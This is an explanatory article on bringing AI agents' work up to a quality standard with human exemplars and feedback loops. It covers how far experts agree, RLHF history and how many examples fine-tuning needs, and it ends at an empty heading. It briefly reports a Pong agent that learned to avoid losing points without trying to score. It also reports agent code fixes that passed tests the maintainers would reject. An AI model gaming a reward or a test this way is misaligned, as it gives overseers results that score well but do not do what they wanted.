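# Using Human Exemplars and Feedback Loops to Bring AI Agents' Work up to a Quality Standard

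## What exemplars and feedback loops do

People who give an AI agent skilled work usually want the result to meet a quality standard. The standard is what a given group of people would accept as good work on that task, whether or not they can put it into words. Teachers and editors have long taught such standards through examples and corrections, and people now do the same with agents. An exemplar is a piece of human work that shows what meets the standard. A feedback loop is a cycle in which the agent works, people judge the work, and their judgement changes how the agent works next.

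Some work hardly needs exemplars or feedback loops because a program can check it, for example by testing whether a sum is right or whether code runs. *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (Ye and Benton, 2026) credits large gains in mathematics and programming to training against such checks. It calls tasks that nobody can verify easily and objectively "fuzzy", and its examples include diplomacy and moral philosophy. The outcome of such work often doesn't show how good the work was either. *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) notes that a strong legal brief can lose on bad facts, and a weak one can win because the law plainly favours its side.

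Even in software, where tests are plentiful, passing them does not show that the work is good. *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), a study by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, compared test results with maintainers' judgments. It used SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real problems from open-source projects, which counts an agent's fix as correct if it passes a set of automatic tests. METR asked four active maintainers, who decide which changes go into a project, to review 296 fixes, most of which had passed the tests, by five AI models. They also reviewed 47 human-written fixes that the projects had already accepted. Nobody told them whether a person or an AI had written each fix. They accepted only 68% of the human-written fixes, so METR scaled the AI results against that figure. After this adjustment, the maintainers' acceptance rate for the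 AI fixes was about 24 percentage points below the test score, and roughly half of the AI fixes that passed the tests would have been rejected. The problems included poor style, ignoring the project's conventions, breaking other code and failing to solve the original problem.

The maintainers accepted 68% of the human fixes, all of which their own projects had already taken, but rated about 85% of them as at least four-fifths of the way to acceptable. Much of the disagreement was about finishing touches. METR cautions that the agents had one attempt each, with no reviewer's comments to respond to, and that better prompting could probably fix many of the faults. Models newer than those in the sample, which date from late 2025 at the latest, may also do better. The study is therefore good evidence of what tests miss, but weak evidence of any limit on what agents can do, particularly when they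 get feedback.

Tests also reject good work. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* describes a task whose tests require a function with a specific name, so many valid solutions that don't use that name fail. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise coding evaluations* attributes the problem to developers writing such tests to check one particular change, not as a general standard for the task. METR found this error in only one of the 27 problems it checked, but the sample was small and not random.

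### Models, agents and training

A language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to predict what comes next, and it writes by making that prediction over and over. Its learning is stored in its weights, the millions or billions of numbers that training adjusts. A prompt is the text a person gives the model to work from, such as instructions, background documents or examples.

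An agent is a language model that carries out a task over several steps, often with tools, and delivers a result. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists memory, a computer interface and web browsers among the usual tools, and notes that agents pursue their goals with much less human oversight. Less oversight makes the quality standard harder to enforce. Someone who asks a chatbot for a paragraph can object to it straight away, but if they delegate a whole report to an agent, they may see it only after the agent has made dozens of small choices about what to read and what to leave out.

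People can give an agent exemplars and corrections in two ways. They can put exemplars in the prompt as in-context examples, which leaves the model's weights unchanged, or they can use fine-tuning, which is further training that changes the weights. Fine-tuning may simply teach the model to produce text like the exemplars. It may also use a reward, which is a numerical score for work the model produces, and training then makes high-scoring work more likely. For fuzzy tasks, that score has to come from people's judgement, usually through a grader, a language model that scores work in place of a human expert.

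Exemplars help partly because even well-written instructions leave a lot open. The AI company Anthropic observes in its advice on testing agents that two engineers can read the same specification and come away with different ideas of how an AI should handle unusual cases. It recommends writing tests that spell out the expected behaviour. Where no adequate test exists, a good exemplar shows some of what is expected, and it can also show features of the work that its author would never have thought to list.

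### The loop in order

The details vary a great deal, but the sequence is usually something like this:

1. Choose the experts whose acceptance will count as the standard, and find out how far they agree with one another.
2. Collect exemplars that those experts would accept.
3. Let the agent work on realistic tasks, with the exemplars in its prompt or after fine-tuning on them.
4. Judge the work. Experts may pass or fail it, rank several versions, write comments, or score it against a rubric, which is a written list of criteria, usually weighted.
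5. Apply the judgement by changing the instructions, replacing exemplars or training the model further.
6. Measure the agent on a held-out set: tasks and human judgements that stay out of the loop and serve only to measure it.

One pass through the loop is a round. Later rounds mostly repeat the working, judging, applying and measuring steps, and return to the experts and exemplars only when something looks wrong with them.

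An invented example shows why the order matters. Suppose a policy institute wants an agent to draft two-page research briefings, which its editors pass or fail. The institute picks three senior editors because they already decide what it publishes. From the archive, they choose twelve briefings that they all agree they would publish again. They also set aside twenty topics for measuring the agent's work. The agent drafts briefings on those twenty topics with only a paragraph of instructions, and the editors pass five.

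The institute then starts the feedback loop by putting four of the twelve exemplars in the agent's prompt and giving it thirty other topics. Eleven drafts pass. The editors write short notes on the faults in the rest, such as a main finding that doesn't appear until page two, or a recommendation based on one small study that can't support it. The instructions didn't mention either fault. One editor hadn't realized that she required the main finding on page one until she read a draft where it came later.

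The institute adds two sentences to the instructions and swaps one exemplar for a briefing that handles thin evidence well. The agent redrafts the thirty briefings and 22 pass, but the editors' notes were about those same topics, so this is little evidence of how well the agent will handle a new one. On the twenty held-out topics, the editors pass nine drafts, up from five. That is probably progress, although with so few topics a gain of four could be luck. The institute never gives the agent the editors' opinions of the held-out drafts, because those topics would then no longer show how well it handles new ones. If the next round brings no further gain, the institute can look for better exemplars or save judged drafts until it has enough for fine-tuning.

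### From comparisons to rubrics

The loop predates today's language models. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) used it to train agents in simulated robotics and Atari games, aiming at tasks that people can recognise when done well but can't necessarily demonstrate, such as a backflip by a one-legged robot. A person watched two clips of the robot, each a second or two long, and picked the better one. A separate model learned to score the robot's behaviour so that the gap between two clips' scores predicted the person's choice, much as the gap between two chess players' ratings predicts who will win. These scores served as the robot's reward. The robot learned to do backflips reliably from 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour.

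"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" mainly added scale to earlier work, showing that people could steer a complex system by judging less than 1% of what the agent did. It also showed that people have to keep judging while the agent learns. When all the comparisons were gathered at the start, an agent playing Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points without ever trying to score, which led to very long rallies. The basic reason to work in rounds is that early comparisons cover only early behaviour, so when the agent starts doing new things, the reward for them is a guess until somebody judges those too.

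In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) applied the method to summaries of Reddit posts, using about 65,000 human comparisons. They argued that a model trained only to imitate human text gets no signal that inventing a fact is worse than choosing a different synonym, and that it imitates the bad examples along with the good. Their results support this. Judges preferred the summaries of a model trained on comparisons to the human-written ones 61% of the time, against 43% for a model ten times larger that had only imitated. The human summaries were not very hard to beat, since they came from the people who had written the posts and not from professional editors. Correcting for summary length lowered the preference for the feedback-trained models by about five points, though judges still preferred the largest model's summaries about 65% of the time.

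Stiennon and colleagues also contributed a more careful way of working with labellers, the people paid to compare outputs. In an earlier project, labellers had approved summaries that the researchers thought fairly poor. So Stiennon and colleagues trained their labellers, answered questions in a shared chat room and kept checking the labellers' judgements against the researchers' own. Labellers ended up agreeing with researchers 77% of the time. The researchers agreed with one another 73% of the time, so even the people who set the standard differed on about one comparison in four.

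InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, combined demonstrations and comparisons for general-purpose requests. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, hired about 40 contractors using a screening test. The contractors wrote example answers, which went into a set of about 13,000 prompts for fine-tuning OpenAI's GPT-3. They also ranked four to nine of the models' answers to each of about 33,000 prompts, and those rankings supplied the reward. The test prompts came from customers whose data was not used in training.

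GPT-3 did better with a few examples in its prompt than without them. Fine-tuning on the demonstrations improved it further, and training on the rankings improved it again. The contractors preferred the answers of the resulting InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion weights to those of the original GPT-3 with 175 billion. At equal size, they preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time, or 71% when GPT-3 had examples in its prompt. A second group of contractors, who had produced none of the training data, had similar preferences. This is some evidence that the model had learned more than the tastes of 40 people, although the second group came from the same suppliers. Ouyang and colleagues described the result as alignment to "the stated preferences of a specific group of people", mostly their labellers and researchers.

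Practice in 2025 and 2026 keeps this outline but changes the form of the judgement from a ranking, which records only which answer is better, to a rubric, which gives reasons that a grader can apply to new work. HealthBench, for instance, pairs health conversations with criteria that physicians wrote and weighted by importance. *Rubricon* (2026) uses it both to assess automatically written rubrics and to train models. A small amount of data can be enough to improve a model. In *ComplexConstraints and Beyond* (2026), training on about 1,000 expert-curated examples with rubrics raised a model's score by 8.4 percentage points on a benchmark that other people had written.

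Ranking answers can still work better than scoring them with a rubric. Yang and colleagues had practising lawyers judge answers to 30 legal tasks, which a language model had written at three intended levels of quality. When the lawyers compared answers in pairs, their rankings had an average correlation of 0.91 with the intended order, where 1 is a perfect match. Their rubric scores had a correlation of only 0.15 and took more than twice as long to produce. The study tested one set of rubrics in one profession, and the levels of quality came from different prompts to the same model, so the result may well not generalise. Still, it suggests that experts can judge quality much less accurately when they have to break their judgement into separate criteria.

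The judges have also changed. InstructGPT's contractors needed good sense and a careful reading of the instructions, but only someone who knows financial analysis can list what makes one sound. 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* ("Their new job is teaching AI to replace them", 2026), a Chinese news feature, describes a project in which several hundred people wrote questions for a chatbot, then an ideal answer to each, then a detailed list of what made the answer ideal. Each task took hours and produced both an exemplar and a rubric. The recruiter was Mercor, a start-up that sells training data to AI companies. According to The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026), Mercor pays 30,000 contractors a total of more than $4 million a day.

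## Choosing the experts and measuring how far they agree

The loop starts with choosing judges, and different judges can reach opposite verdicts on the same work. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) asked graduates of creative writing programmes and three AI models from 2024 to write short passages in the style of famous authors. Readers then chose between a human passage and an AI one without knowing which was which. When the models were given only instructions and a few examples, 28 readers with the same graduate training strongly preferred the human writing, with an odds ratio of 0.13 for quality, where 1 means no preference and lower numbers favour the humans. The 516 college-educated general readers tended to prefer the AI writing, with an odds ratio of 1.82. After models were fine-tuned on an author's complete works,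 both groups preferred the AI writing, though the general readers liked it more.

Neither group was wrong. The trained readers came from the same pool as the human writers, so they may partly have rewarded the habits of their own profession, but a literary publisher might want that. The sensible choice is usually the people whose approval the work already needs, such as the senior editors at the invented policy institute. If the institute's briefings mostly went to one minister's office, its advisers might be better judges.

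### One expert, a panel or several standards

Using one expert is the quickest option and gives the agent a coherent target. It suits work that one person signs off anyway. Chrome for Developers' *Build an expert judge*, a guide to making automatic graders, says a single expert is fine for getting started, but the grader will inherit that person's biases. A lone expert can also be inconsistent without anyone noticing, so the guide suggests that the expert relabel a random tenth of the work a week later, without seeing the earlier labels.

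A second expert exposes disagreements, and a third can break ties. A majority vote can also remove individual slips. If three editors share a standard and each independently misjudges 10% of drafts, the majority will misjudge only about 3%. But if all three tend to overrate confident prose, their errors aren't independent and voting won't help. Panels can also be erratic. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) cites two experiments at NeurIPS, a large AI conference, in which separate committees reviewed the same submissions. One committee rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted.

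The third option is to keep the experts' standards separate. Each expert's exemplars, verdicts and comments stay together, and the agent works to one expert's standard at a time. This preserves differences that a vote would hide, including some of the variety in the agent's output. It takes more work, because every standard needs its own examples and measurements, and somebody has to decide which standard applies to which job. That decision is easy if one editor handles health policy and another handles defence, but much harder if the agent doesn't know who will read the work.

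The choice between these options depends on how far the experts agree, so it makes sense to have at least two of them judge the same work first.

### Cohen's kappa

The simplest measure is the percentage of verdicts that match, but two people can match often by luck. If both pass nearly everything, they will agree on nearly everything even if neither reads the drafts. Cohen's kappa subtracts the agreement that chance alone would give:

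kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no better than chance, and a negative number means worse than chance. Suppose two of the institute's editors each judge the same 100 drafts, with these invented results:

| | Second editor passes | Second editor fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First editor passes | 50 | 20 | 70 |
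| First editor fails | 10 | 20 | 30 |
| Total | 60 | 40 | 100 |

The two editors agree on 70 of the 100 drafts, so observed agreement is 70%. The first editor passes 70% of drafts and the second passes 60%. If their verdicts were independent, both would pass a draft 42% of the time (0.7 × 0.6) and both would fail it 12% of the time (0.3 × 0.4). Chance agreement is therefore 54%, and kappa is (0.70 − 0.54) / (1 − 0.54), or about 0.35. This means the editors achieved about a third of the possible agreement beyond chance. Chrome for Developers recommends a kappa of at least 0.61 before a team builds a grader, though this threshold for "substantial" agreement is only a convention.

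"Chance" is a slightly misleading word here because, as *Multi-Label Agreement* (2026) points out, nobody observes chance agreement directly. It comes from an assumption about how the judges would spread their verdicts if they weren't responding to the same things in the work. Cohen's version bases that assumption on each judge's own pass rate.

The assumption matters most when nearly everything passes. Kim and colleagues had pairs of scientists decide whether 908 individual criticisms, taken from human and AI peer reviews, were correct. The scientists agreed on 85.8% of them, but kappa was 0.28. They accepted the great majority of the criticisms, so the agreement expected by chance was already about 80%, which left little room for agreement above chance. Gwet's AC1, an alternative measure that makes a different assumption about chance agreement, was 0.82. *Counting on Consensus* (2026) notes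 that some recent studies with lopsided verdicts report AC1 beside kappa. Because the assumptions differ, reporting both is better than replacing one with the other without saying so. Publishing the table of counts is better still, because readers can then calculate either measure.

Kappa also gives some idea of whether a group has a shared standard to copy. When Chakrabarty and colleagues had readers judge the quality of the passages from prompted models, kappa was 0.41 among the trained readers and 0.08 among the general readers, who had an average preference but hardly shared a standard.

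Fleiss' kappa measures agreement among three or more judges. Krippendorff's alpha also works with ordered scores and missing ratings. The intraclass correlation (ICC) is roughly the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between the pieces of work.

### How far specialists agree about AI output

Specialists agree almost perfectly when the question is narrow enough. For *SycoEval-EM* (2026), two physicians read 95 conversations and judged whether a model had given in to a simulated patient, with a kappa of 0.94. *MKA* (2026) breaks professional tasks into fine-grained pass/fail criteria, and its human raters agreed on 99.8% of verdicts, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.996.

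Experts usually agree less on broader questions. In *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (2026), ten physicians judged answers from five models. Their average kappa was 0.61 on whether an answer was correct, but their alpha was only 0.21 on how difficult the questions were. For *GDPval* (2025), OpenAI's test of realistic professional tasks, people from the relevant occupation compared whole pieces of finished work and agreed 71% of the time. Agreement varies with the task even within one profession. Physicians in *Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI* (2026) agreed with one another 77% of the time on one set of cases and 88% on another.

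Psychiatrists had some of the lowest agreement. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), three psychiatrists rated 360 AI responses to invented messages about mental health. They used eight five-point scales, such as empathy and correctness, after a 90-minute session to align their use of the rubric. The ICC for a single psychiatrist ranged from 0.09 to 0.30, so differences between the responses accounted for at most 30% of the variation in ratings on any scale. The psychiatrists disagreed more about responses that risked supporting suicidal thoughts than about those on attention deficit disorder, even though a mistake about suicide could lead to a death.

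Shared standards are still possible in mental health. In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, Bentley, Belli and colleagues (2026) had six clinicians rate 90 simulated conversations involving suicide risk, and their agreement (alpha) was 0.77. The clinicians trained beforehand, filled in a form with 30 specific items, and got feedback on their agreement as they went along. They also all worked for the company that developed the rubric, so the study can't show how much of the agreement came from the form and how much from the shared workplace.

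The most common remaining disagreement was between "best practice" and "high potential for harm", the two ends of the scale. One reason may be that a single harmful item on the form determined the rating for a whole area of safety, so two clinicians who differed on one item could end up with opposite ratings for that area.

### Error or a real difference in judgement

Averaging the experts' judgments makes sense if they share one standard and sometimes misapply it, but much less sense if they hold different standards. Kappa can be low in either case, though the pattern of disagreement would differ.

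Jafari and colleagues' psychiatrists disagreed in one direction, whereas random error should fall in both. On a scale for how clearly a response conveyed the AI's limits, one psychiatrist gave 332 of the 360 responses a 2. Another gave 170 responses a 4, and the first gave 163 of those a 2. Interviews showed that the stricter psychiatrist wanted an explicit reminder that the user was talking to an AI and not a professional, while the more lenient one was satisfied if the response didn't claim to be therapy and suggested professional help. Both positions are reasonable, and averaging the 2 and the 4 gives a 3 that represents neither.

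Averaging all three psychiatrists' scores raised the overall ICC from 0.27 to 0.53, but averaging more scores has this effect mathematically, whatever caused the disagreement. The increase shows that a similar panel would produce a similar average, not that anyone holds the average view. Averaging can also fail to raise the ICC much when experts have little to judge. In *Distinct Profiles of Run-to-Run Score Reliability and Expert-Panel Alignment* (2025), counselling experts rated AI counsellors talking to simulated clients. Averaging raised the ICC from 0.20–0.26 to about 0.8 on most scales, but to only 0.30 on one. That scale needed a client who showed some resistance, and the simulated clients rarely did.

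A second test is whether an expert's past scores predict that expert's future scores better than other people's scores do. They wouldn't if disagreement were only noise. In *Aggregate vs. Personalized Judges in Business Idea Evaluation*, Hirota, Taniguchi and colleagues (2026) collected experts' scores for about 300 AI-written product ideas on six scales, including technical validity and market size. Agreement on exact scores was often close to zero. They then showed a grader model past scores from either the expert it had to match or other experts. On most scales, and with models of several sizes, the grader matched the expert better when it saw that expert's own scores.

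Part of that advantage could come from learning how strict each expert is, since a grader can tell from a handful of scores that someone rarely gives a 4. Consistent with this, the experts agreed more about which ideas belonged in the better half than about the exact scores. Experts who differ mainly in strictness may need to agree on a pass mark more than they need separate standards.

Not every disagreement between experts is a clash of philosophies, and the strongest evidence for this comes from medicine. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed about 61,000 yes/no verdicts by 186 physicians on whether AI answers met particular criteria. The physicians split on 22.5% of cases. With 77% of the work passing, that gives a kappa of a little under 0.4, close to the invented editors' 0.35. Yet which physician was judging explained only 2.4%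 of the variation in verdicts, so few of them were consistently harsh or lenient.

Missing information mattered more. Physicians disagreed on 28% of cases where the conversation lacked context or was ambiguously worded, compared with 13% where nothing was uncertain and 13% where the medicine was uncertain but the question was clear. Experts can apparently agree that an answer handles real uncertainty well when the question is clear. These differences account for only about 3% of the variation in disagreement, though. Much of the rest could come from inconsistency in each physician's own judgments, which wasn't measured because no physician judged the same case twice. Borgohain and Mariathas cite an earlier study in which pathologists who re-examined borderline breast biopsies repeated their own diagnosis only 53% of the time.

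Each explanation is therefore right in some cases, and a team can check which applies to its own experts. In the invented example, the first editor passes more drafts than the second. If the second were only stricter, she would never pass a draft the first had failed, but she does so ten times. The editors are either making mistakes or looking for different things. Having each of them judge twenty old drafts again, without seeing their earlier verdicts, would show how much of the disagreement comes from inconsistency.

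### Experts who can't fully state their standard

If experts have separate standards, one option is to ask each expert to write theirs down. Lin, Hirota and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard* with nine experts, three from language-technology research and six from the IT industry. The experts had scored business proposals that AI systems generated from patents. Lin and colleagues tried to get Llama-3.1-8B, a small model that Meta released in 2024, to predict each expert's scores, and counted only exact matches as correct.

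With no examples, the model was right 16% of the time on average. Adding a few of the expert's scored examples to the prompt raised the average to 27% and improved accuracy for all nine experts. Fine-tuning on each expert's scores gave an average of 33%. Some experts were much easier to imitate than others, but no method exceeded 46% accuracy for any expert.

Lin and colleagues also tested the written standards with a different method, model editing, which makes targeted changes to a model's weights and is normally used to update facts. Editing the model with a few scored examples and a description of the expert's background gave 29% accuracy on average. When they added the criteria that the expert had described in a questionnaire, accuracy fell for seven of the nine experts, by as much as 13 percentage points, stayed the same for one and rose for one. When they also added the experts' reasoning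 about sample proposals, accuracy was again lower for seven experts than with the background description alone.

One explanation is that much of the experts' judgement is tacit. They can recognise a promising proposal, but their account of how they do it leaves out a lot and may be partly wrong. Hirota and colleagues' results fit this explanation, since a grader with only the rubric had almost no agreement with the experts on many of the scales. The invented editor who didn't know one of her own requirements until a draft broke it illustrates the same problem.

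The experiment is weaker evidence against written criteria than it looks. Model editing may be a poor way to convey a general rule, and Lin and colleagues didn't test the same criteria in a prompt, where a current model would normally receive them. The experts filled in the questionnaires after scoring, so their answers may describe a later view or a tidier version of how they scored. Exact matching also treats a near miss as a complete failure. The model was bad at the task without examples. If the scales had four or five points, as Hirota and colleagues' did, it did worse than random guessing, which would have been right 20–25% of the time. The finding that examples help is more secure because it held for every expert, but a stronger model might get far more from the criteria.

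The experts' standards also changed over time. When they rescored some proposals about three months later, 37.5% of the scores stayed the same and the rest changed by one point. The sample may have been very small, since the reported percentages are all multiples of one eighth. Still, if an expert's own scores change this much, we can't expect a model to match them every time.

### What to do when kappa is low

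The easiest remedy for low agreement is to clarify the task. Chrome for Developers suggests grouping the disputed samples, reading each expert's reasons, rewriting the rubric to cover those cases, and repeating until kappa reaches 0.61. The physicians' results suggest looking for missing information first. If one editor imagines a minister reading the briefing and the other imagines a specialist, naming the reader in the instructions could settle several disputes at once. The editors should then judge new drafts, because agreement on the old ones may only show that they remember the discussion.

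If clarification isn't enough, the next step is to split the criteria. The psychiatrists' scale for an AI's limits could become one yes/no question about whether the response states that it comes from an AI and another about whether it suggests professional help. The psychiatrists would probably agree on both answers. They would still disagree about whether it is essential to state that the response comes from an AI, but that disagreement is much clearer, and whoever is responsible for the chatbot can settle it.

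High agreement on small criteria shows that people read them the same way, but it is weak evidence that the criteria add up to good work. The lawyers in Yang and colleagues' study judged answers better as a whole than with a rubric. Voting on each criterion can also approve work that nobody wants. Suppose one editor fails a draft for its sources, another for its structure and a third for its recommendation, and each passes it on the other two. Every criterion passes by two votes to one, although all three editors would reject the draft. It is safer to collect an overall verdict as well and let that decide.

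Some disagreements remain after all this, and it is then more honest to keep separate standards than to average them. Jafari and colleagues doubt that longer discussion would have helped their psychiatrists, and worry that it would produce conformity instead of independent judgement. They recommend asking experts to describe their approach before they start, keeping that description attached to their ratings, and sending the most disputed kinds of case to a person. A crisis line could then rely on the experts whose approach suits callers in danger. The choice is harder for a general-purpose chatbot, because the next user could be in danger or only curious.

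The institute has an easier choice. Suppose its editors reread their thirty disputed drafts and find that they disagreed on twelve because the instructions were unclear, so they fix the instructions. The other eighteen are on topics with little evidence, where the first editor accepts a cautious recommendation and the second wants none. The head of the institute could side with one editor. Or the institute could offer two kinds of briefing and let each editor set the standard for one. One kind would be for officials who have to decide this week, and the other for readers who can wait for better evidence.

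## Collecting and selecting the examples

Once a team knows whose standard the agent should meet, it needs examples of work that meets that standard. These can come from an archive, from experts who write them for the purpose, or from the agent's own drafts after an expert has corrected them.

### Where exemplars come from

Published work is usually the cheapest source, and somebody has already accepted it. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) uses sections of academic papers and Wikipedia articles, along with prize-level fiction, as its standard of good writing. But people publish work for many reasons besides its quality. For example, the Reddit summaries in Stiennon and colleagues' study were public, but judges usually preferred summaries written by a model. Published work also tends to come without the request it answered or the sources its author rejected, so an agent can learn from a published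 briefing what the result should look like, but not how to choose among search results.

A team can commission experts to supply those missing parts by answering exactly the requests that the agent will get and recording their steps as they go. However, *Deep Research* (2025), a survey of AI systems that carry out research, describes collecting expert demonstrations by hand as laborious, expensive and hard to scale. A small group of experts also brings its own habits, which the agent may copy along with the skill.

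Corrected drafts show how to recover from the mistakes this agent makes. Experts' own demonstrations seldom do, because experts seldom make the same mistakes. *Imitation Learning for Multi-turn LM Agents via On-policy Expert Corrections* (2025) tested this on software tasks. Corrected runs improved the agent more than complete expert demonstrations did, uncorrected runs helped little if at all, and a mixture of corrections and demonstrations worked best. *A Few Teacher Steps Go a Long Way* (2026) also found that corrections gave more improvement for the money. It argues that the expert needn't finish the task, because the later steps would start from situations the agent rarely reaches alone. The experts in both studies were stronger AI models. A human editor in a hurry might fix the obvious faults but leave the agent's weak structure in place, which would make the draft a poor exemplar.

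Many teams use a stronger model's work as examples instead of a person's, but the strongest model doesn't always produce the best examples. For *OpenThoughts-Agent*, Raoof, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) had five models demonstrate the same kinds of task and trained a smaller model on each set of demonstrations. GPT-5.3-Codex scored highest of the five on the benchmarks, but the agent trained on its demonstrations was the weakest, with an average score of 12%. The agent trained on demonstrations from GLM-4.7, an older and weaker model, averaged 18%.

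### LIMA and the case for a small set

*LIMA* (2023), by Zhou, Liu and colleagues, is the best-known argument that a few good examples are enough. They fine-tuned a Meta model with 65 billion weights on 1,000 requests paired with answers. They took 400 of these pairs from Stack Exchange's question-and-answer forums, 200 from wikiHow, 150 from a Reddit forum for short stories and 50 from an existing collection of language tasks, and wrote the other 200 themselves.

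"LIMA: Less Is More for Alignment" took popular questions from many Stack Exchange forums and kept the top answer only if readers had given it a score of at least ten. It then dropped answers that were very short or long, used the first person, or referred to other answers. Selecting by score didn't work on Reddit, where the most popular answers were often jokes or trolling, so the Reddit examples were picked by hand.

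Human judges rated the resulting model's answers to 300 new requests as equal to or better than GPT-4's 43% of the time, and tended to prefer them to answers from a model of the same size trained on 52,000 examples. Zhou and colleagues proposed that a model learns almost all its knowledge from its initial training on text, and that fine-tuning mainly teaches it which style and format to use. They called this the superficial alignment hypothesis.

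They also varied the training set to see what mattered, using a smaller model and having GPT-3.5 Turbo score the answers from 1 to 6 for helpfulness:

- **Quality:** 2,000 filtered Stack Exchange examples scored about half a point higher than 2,000 unfiltered ones.
- **Variety:** 2,000 examples from Stack Exchange scored higher than 2,000 from wikiHow, where every request is a "how to" question. The two sites differ in other ways too, as Zhou and colleagues acknowledge.
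- **Quantity:** Using up to 16 times as many Stack Exchange examples made no clear difference.

Adding a missing kind of example had a large effect for Zhou and colleagues. Their 1,000 examples contained no multi-turn conversations. When they added thirty, the share of excellent replies in ten test conversations rose from 45% to 76%.

However, a general helpfulness score may reward good style and miss errors of substance. *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (2024) used tests with objective answers and found that performance kept rising with more examples. On mathematics and multi-step reasoning questions, a handful of examples gave models the right style, but their answers could still improve a lot.

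### LIMI: 78 demonstrations for an agent

*LIMI* (Xiao, Jiang et al., 2025) applied the same idea to agents that write software and carry out research. Sixty of its 78 requests came from the real work of developers and researchers. For the other 18, GPT-5 wrote requests that could have led to changes programmers had made to popular open-source projects. PhD students in computer science checked that the requests matched the changes, and the team chose 18 from the several thousand this produced.

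Four PhD students then worked through all 78 tasks with GPT-5, retrying each one until it succeeded. Each demonstration recorded the model's reasoning, its use of tools, the results, and the student's comments and clarifications. The demonstrations averaged 42,400 tokens, the words and parts of words that a model reads. Although the set covered few tasks, it contained about 3.3 million tokens, over four times as many as LIMA's 1,000 examples.

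Xiao and colleagues fine-tuned GLM-4.5, a model with 355 billion weights, on these demonstrations and on three public datasets. They compared the results on AgencyBench, a set of long software and research tasks:

| Training data | Examples | AgencyBench score |
|---|---|---|
| None (GLM-4.5 as released) | 0 | 45.1% |
| LIMI | 78 | 73.5% |
| Public agent demonstrations | 260 | 29.2% |
| Public web-research dataset | 7,610 | 36.7% |
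| Public programming dataset | 10,000 | 47.8% |

This is strong evidence that thousands of badly matched examples can help less than a few well-matched ones, and can even do harm. It is weaker evidence that 78 examples are enough in general, because AgencyBench has only ten tasks and comes from the same research group. Some training requests may also have been close to the test tasks. The paper's example of a rich request is a five-part project to build the board game Gomoku, and so is one of the test tasks.

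The gains on other benchmarks were much smaller. The published averages for these include AgencyBench itself. Without it, the average rose from 42.1% to 45.6% inside the software environment where the students had recorded the demonstrations, and from 48.7% to 50.0% outside it. GLM-4.5 did worse inside the environment than outside it, so the demonstrations probably taught it partly how to use the environment's tools. Xiao and colleagues didn't compare 78 demonstrations with several hundred of the same kind, which would be the fairest test of whether more would help.

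### When more examples help

Studies that compare different numbers of examples mostly find that more examples help. *Structured Distillation of Web Agent Capabilities Enables Generalization* (2026) trained an agent to use websites. The agent completed 32.0% of tasks with 285 demonstrations, barely more than without any. It completed 40.2% with 1,430 and 41.5% with 2,322, so the gains were shrinking by then.

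*Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (Zou, Ma and colleagues, 2026) offers evidence that both the quality and the number of examples matter. Zou and colleagues fine-tuned a model on 2,852 long demonstrations of command-line work, and it scored 55.8% on a benchmark called Terminal-Bench 2.0. Other teams had trained the same model on about 32,000 and 327,000 worse demonstrations and reached only 52.8% and 49.4%. The full set of 2,852 also produced better results than 1,000 of the same demonstrations, with no sign of levelling off, so more examples of that quality would probably have raised the score further.

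What the extra examples add also matters. Raoof and colleagues found that recording more attempts at the same tasks stopped helping somewhere between 31,600 and 100,000 demonstrations. Rewriting some of the tasks in thousands of new ways kept the scores rising, even though the underlying problems were the same.

Selection may matter less when the set is small and the selection method is crude. *A Systematic Evaluation of Trajectory Data Curation for LoRA Fine-Tuning* (Han, 2026) found that going from 500 to 1,000 programming demonstrations cut a small model's prediction error by about 13%. Choosing the 500 with the best automatic quality scores, instead of 500 at random, cut it by less than 1%. At 2,000 demonstrations, selection cut the error by 3.6%. But the quality score measured things like how often an agent repeated a failed command, which is very different from an expert's opinion,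 and Han didn't measure whether the model completed more tasks.

Dohmatob, Pezeshki and Askari-Hemmat (2025), in *Why Less is More (Sometimes)*, tried to explain such conflicts mathematically. In their simplified model of learning, keeping only hard examples works best when examples are plentiful and their source is already accurate. Otherwise, keeping everything works better. They applied this to published results from AIME, an American mathematics contest. A model trained on 1,000 selected examples scored 56.7%, against 53.3% for one trained on the full pool of 59,000. The test had only thirty questions, so the gap is one question. On the hardest questions, larger training sets did better by much wider margins, scoring 28% with 1,000 examples, 52% with 10,000 and 65% with a million.

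The results are fairly consistent once we account for what the examples have to teach. A few can be enough when the model can already do the work and only needs to learn which style or procedure the experts want. It usually needs far more to learn a new skill. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues, 2026) measures the shortest program that gets a model to a given score, counting any examples, prompts or weight changes the program contains. A model trained only to predict text could need a program of megabytes or gigabytes. After further training to make it useful, it could often reach the same score with kilobytes. This suggests that today's models need fewer exemplars than earlier ones, though the measure leaves out the work of finding the right exemplars.

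Most of this evidence comes from demonstrations by AI models on tasks that a program can check. *SFT-TA* (2025) is closer to fuzzy work because it trained models to find themes in qualitative data. Most of the improvement came between 100 and 300 examples. A team with a capable model and a fuzzy task could reasonably start with a few dozen exemplars, then add more as long as results on held-out tasks improve.

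### Selecting the set

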